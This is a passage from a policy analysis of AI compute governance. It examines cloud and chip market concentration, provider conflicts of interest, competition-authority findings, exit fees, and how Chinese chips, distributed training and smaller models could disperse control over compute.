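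A developer that all five refused would have difficulty finding another large cluster. But the compute outside their control is still large in absolute terms. Leaving out the 5 per cent that Chinese companies own, it comes to

0.24 × 17.1 million ≈ 4.1 million H100-equivalents

That is enough for about 200 clusters of 20,000 chips, the size in the earlier example. Much of it is presumably in smaller lots, and nearly all of it already has users, so a banned developer couldn't simply rent a cluster. The gap matters little for supervising the leading developers, because they need enormous clusters, but it matters much more for keeping everyone below a fixed level of capability.

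### What concentration makes worse

Concentration also leaves customers with fewer alternatives, which weakens the argument that they accept a provider's rules by staying. Changing provider is especially hard for a public service. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists the work involved: rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing the systems that identify users and monitor performance, rebuilding models the service has adapted, and retraining staff. A state may have full legal authority over such a service and still be unable in practice to change its provider without disrupting it.

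Concentration also makes regulatory capture more likely. A regulator that supervises twenty providers can check one company's claims about cost or feasibility against the others'. If only three can host a frontier training run, the regulator depends on those three for its evidence and may hesitate to suspend any of them. The companies may well then write the rules themselves, as G42 reportedly did with its security framework.

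Even Nvidia has less power over its large customers than over its small ones. Its four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, an average of 10 to 12.5 per cent each, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Nvidia can blacklist a small neocloud without losing much revenue. If it refused to supply Microsoft or Amazon, it could lose around a tenth of its main business and would give the customer a strong reason to design more of its own chips. Private rules such as Nvidia's 51 per cent condition are therefore easier to enforce against small buyers than large ones, even though the large ones have far more compute.

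A mistake by a large provider also affects many people at once. In October 2025 a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for one Amazon database service in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day. A faulty classifier or an overcautious reading of a new law could do similar damage if a company with a quarter of the cloud market applied it to all its customers.

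States that own little compute face a different kind of dependence. Lehdonvirta has compared compute producers to oil producers, whose control of a critical resource gave them outsized influence in international affairs (quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*). *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) draws a less flattering comparison with the American and British companies that produced oil in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Concession agreements gave those companies exclusive rights over land, and with them a kind of control normally associated with states. Technology companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds and data centres, and Yew and colleagues warn that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means.

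The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because oil companies went to the countries that had the oil, whereas AI companies bring the chips with them. That probably puts today's host countries in a weaker position. Oil-producing states eventually nationalised their fields and could keep pumping, but a state that nationalised a data centre would soon need the same foreign suppliers to replace its outdated chips.

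### Providers that would supervise themselves

Heim and colleagues' proposal works best when the provider and the AI developer are separate companies. In the table above, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in use at the five developers. These three mostly use hardware owned by their own company or its parent, so the provider would be checking itself for about half of this compute.

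OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the rest, largely from companies that have invested in them. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the developer's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both put billions of dollars into Anthropic. These ties have since become more tangled. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon in February 2026. The following table shows some of the resulting conflicts:

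| Compute provider | Its own models | Developers it has invested in | Rivals that rent from it without a known investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Anthropic | Meta |
| Microsoft | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | – |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | – |
| SpaceX | Grok | – | Anthropic, Google |

A provider that suspends a developer it partly owns loses rent and reduces the value of its own stake. It has the opposite incentive with a rival. If SpaceX stopped an Anthropic training run on safety grounds, Anthropic would suspect that SpaceX was protecting Grok, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was, so even a sound decision might persuade few people.

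Oracle doesn't develop a frontier model, but its business with OpenAI limits its independence. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, and Oracle would find it very hard to cut off a customer that large.

Chip companies have similar conflicts. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open. Many developers publish open-weight models there, so the purchase gives Nvidia some control over how finished models spread, which chip companies have mostly lacked. Nvidia could remove a dangerous model from the platform, but it would also decide how to treat models that compete with its own or that developers have adapted to run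 on other companies' chips.

An independent panel could rule on cases involving developers that rent chips, as in other disputes over closed accounts. For companies that use their own chips, an outside auditor would also need direct access to the data centre, because no separate provider can supply the records.

### What competition authorities found

In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received significant rights to shares and revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit what the developer did with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, and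 could raise the cost of changing provider. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The report also warned that cloud partners could see sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not. This is a problem for using providers as verifiers, because checking a developer's claims would involve looking at the size of a training run, when it started and how efficiently it used the chips, all of which a competitor would like to know. A law that required this checking would have to keep the results from the provider's own AI staff.

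In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority completed an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on rented computing infrastructure. Even at the bottom of that range, the two companies alone would score

30² + 30² = 1,800

on the concentration index, so the British market is much more concentrated than the worldwide figures suggest. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. The inquiry blamed technical barriers and the fees that clouds charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing made its software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

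The inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it write conduct rules for each company. In March 2026 the authority decided to start with Microsoft's business software instead, after both companies offered changes to their exit fees and to how their clouds work with others.

The European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing in November 2025. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although they don't meet its usual numerical thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish those two within a year. The third concerns whether the act, which the EU wrote largely with consumer platforms in mind, suits cloud services. From 12 January 2027, a separate law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers.

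### Would more competition make enforcement harder?

Exit fees matter less to a frontier developer than to a hospital or a bank. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and each takes two bytes to store. The file is 2,000 gigabytes. At an illustrative 9 cents a gigabyte, moving it out costs

2,000 × $0.09 = $180

A half-trained model takes up several times more space than a finished one because the developer also has to save information about the training, but the fee for moving it is still tiny compared with the cost of the chips. The developer stays with its provider because of its spending commitments and the shortage of other large clusters.

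Banning exit fees would therefore help ordinary customers escape a provider's rules without making it much easier for a frontier developer to do so. Common technical standards would involve more of a trade-off, because they would make it easier for a developer to leave an unfair provider but also to spread one long training run over several providers so that none of them saw the total compute used.

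Having more large providers would mainly weaken private rules, because a developer could more easily find a provider that didn't impose a particular safety condition. Stricter providers could agree to refuse developers who fail a safety test, but competition law may treat such an agreement as an illegal boycott.

A state's rule could still bind every provider if there were twenty or thirty of them. Supervision would cost more, and a regulator would have to examine some companies with much smaller compliance departments than Amazon's, but American regulators already supervise thousands of banks. Protecting today's cloud companies from competition for the sake of AI safety therefore seems a mistake. The state would gain a little convenience, while customers would remain dependent on companies that often have a stake in the result.

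### What could disperse compute

Specialist clouds are growing quickly from a small base. CoreWeave's revenue passed $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2 per cent market share in the third quarter of 2026 implies revenue of about $3.4 billion, compared with Amazon's $46 billion. SpaceX reached 3 per cent in the year it started selling cloud services. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

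New cloud providers spread control over customers' accounts more than control over chips. Many of these providers depend on Nvidia, so Nvidia's influence could grow as they take business from Amazon and Google, which have their own chips. Google has started selling its chips to other data-centre operators, which gives them an alternative supplier, but Google competes with many of them in the cloud market.

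Chinese chips are the most direct challenge to American control, but their volume is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory chips. However, Chinese companies already own 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and American providers can't stop a training run on those machines. That share comes to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than forty clusters of 20,000.

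A developer might also train one model on chips in many places. Chips normally exchange updates after every training step, which requires very fast links. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

A common approximation for the compute such a run needs is

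training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet and released in March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is eight times as much, but still less than a hundredth of the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example of 20,000 chips for ninety days.

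Compute providers would find runs like these difficult to police because each provider would see only a small job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that methods for recognising training become less accurate when developers divide the work among providers. But the largest developers show little sign of training this way. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but it owned all of them, so spreading out the training did not reduce its control.

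Smaller models may loosen providers' control more than any new supplier would. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. OLMo may be weaker on other tasks, and small models can still need a lot of training. But they need much less hardware to run, so many more companies could host a copy.

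The total supply of compute has also been growing, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued for two years, the total would be about eleven times as large. If Chinese companies kept their 5 per cent share, they would then own over 9 million H100-equivalents, more than half of Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world today. American providers could still control most of the compute, and so most of the largest training runs, but others could train a model as capable as today's best on hardware those providers don't control.
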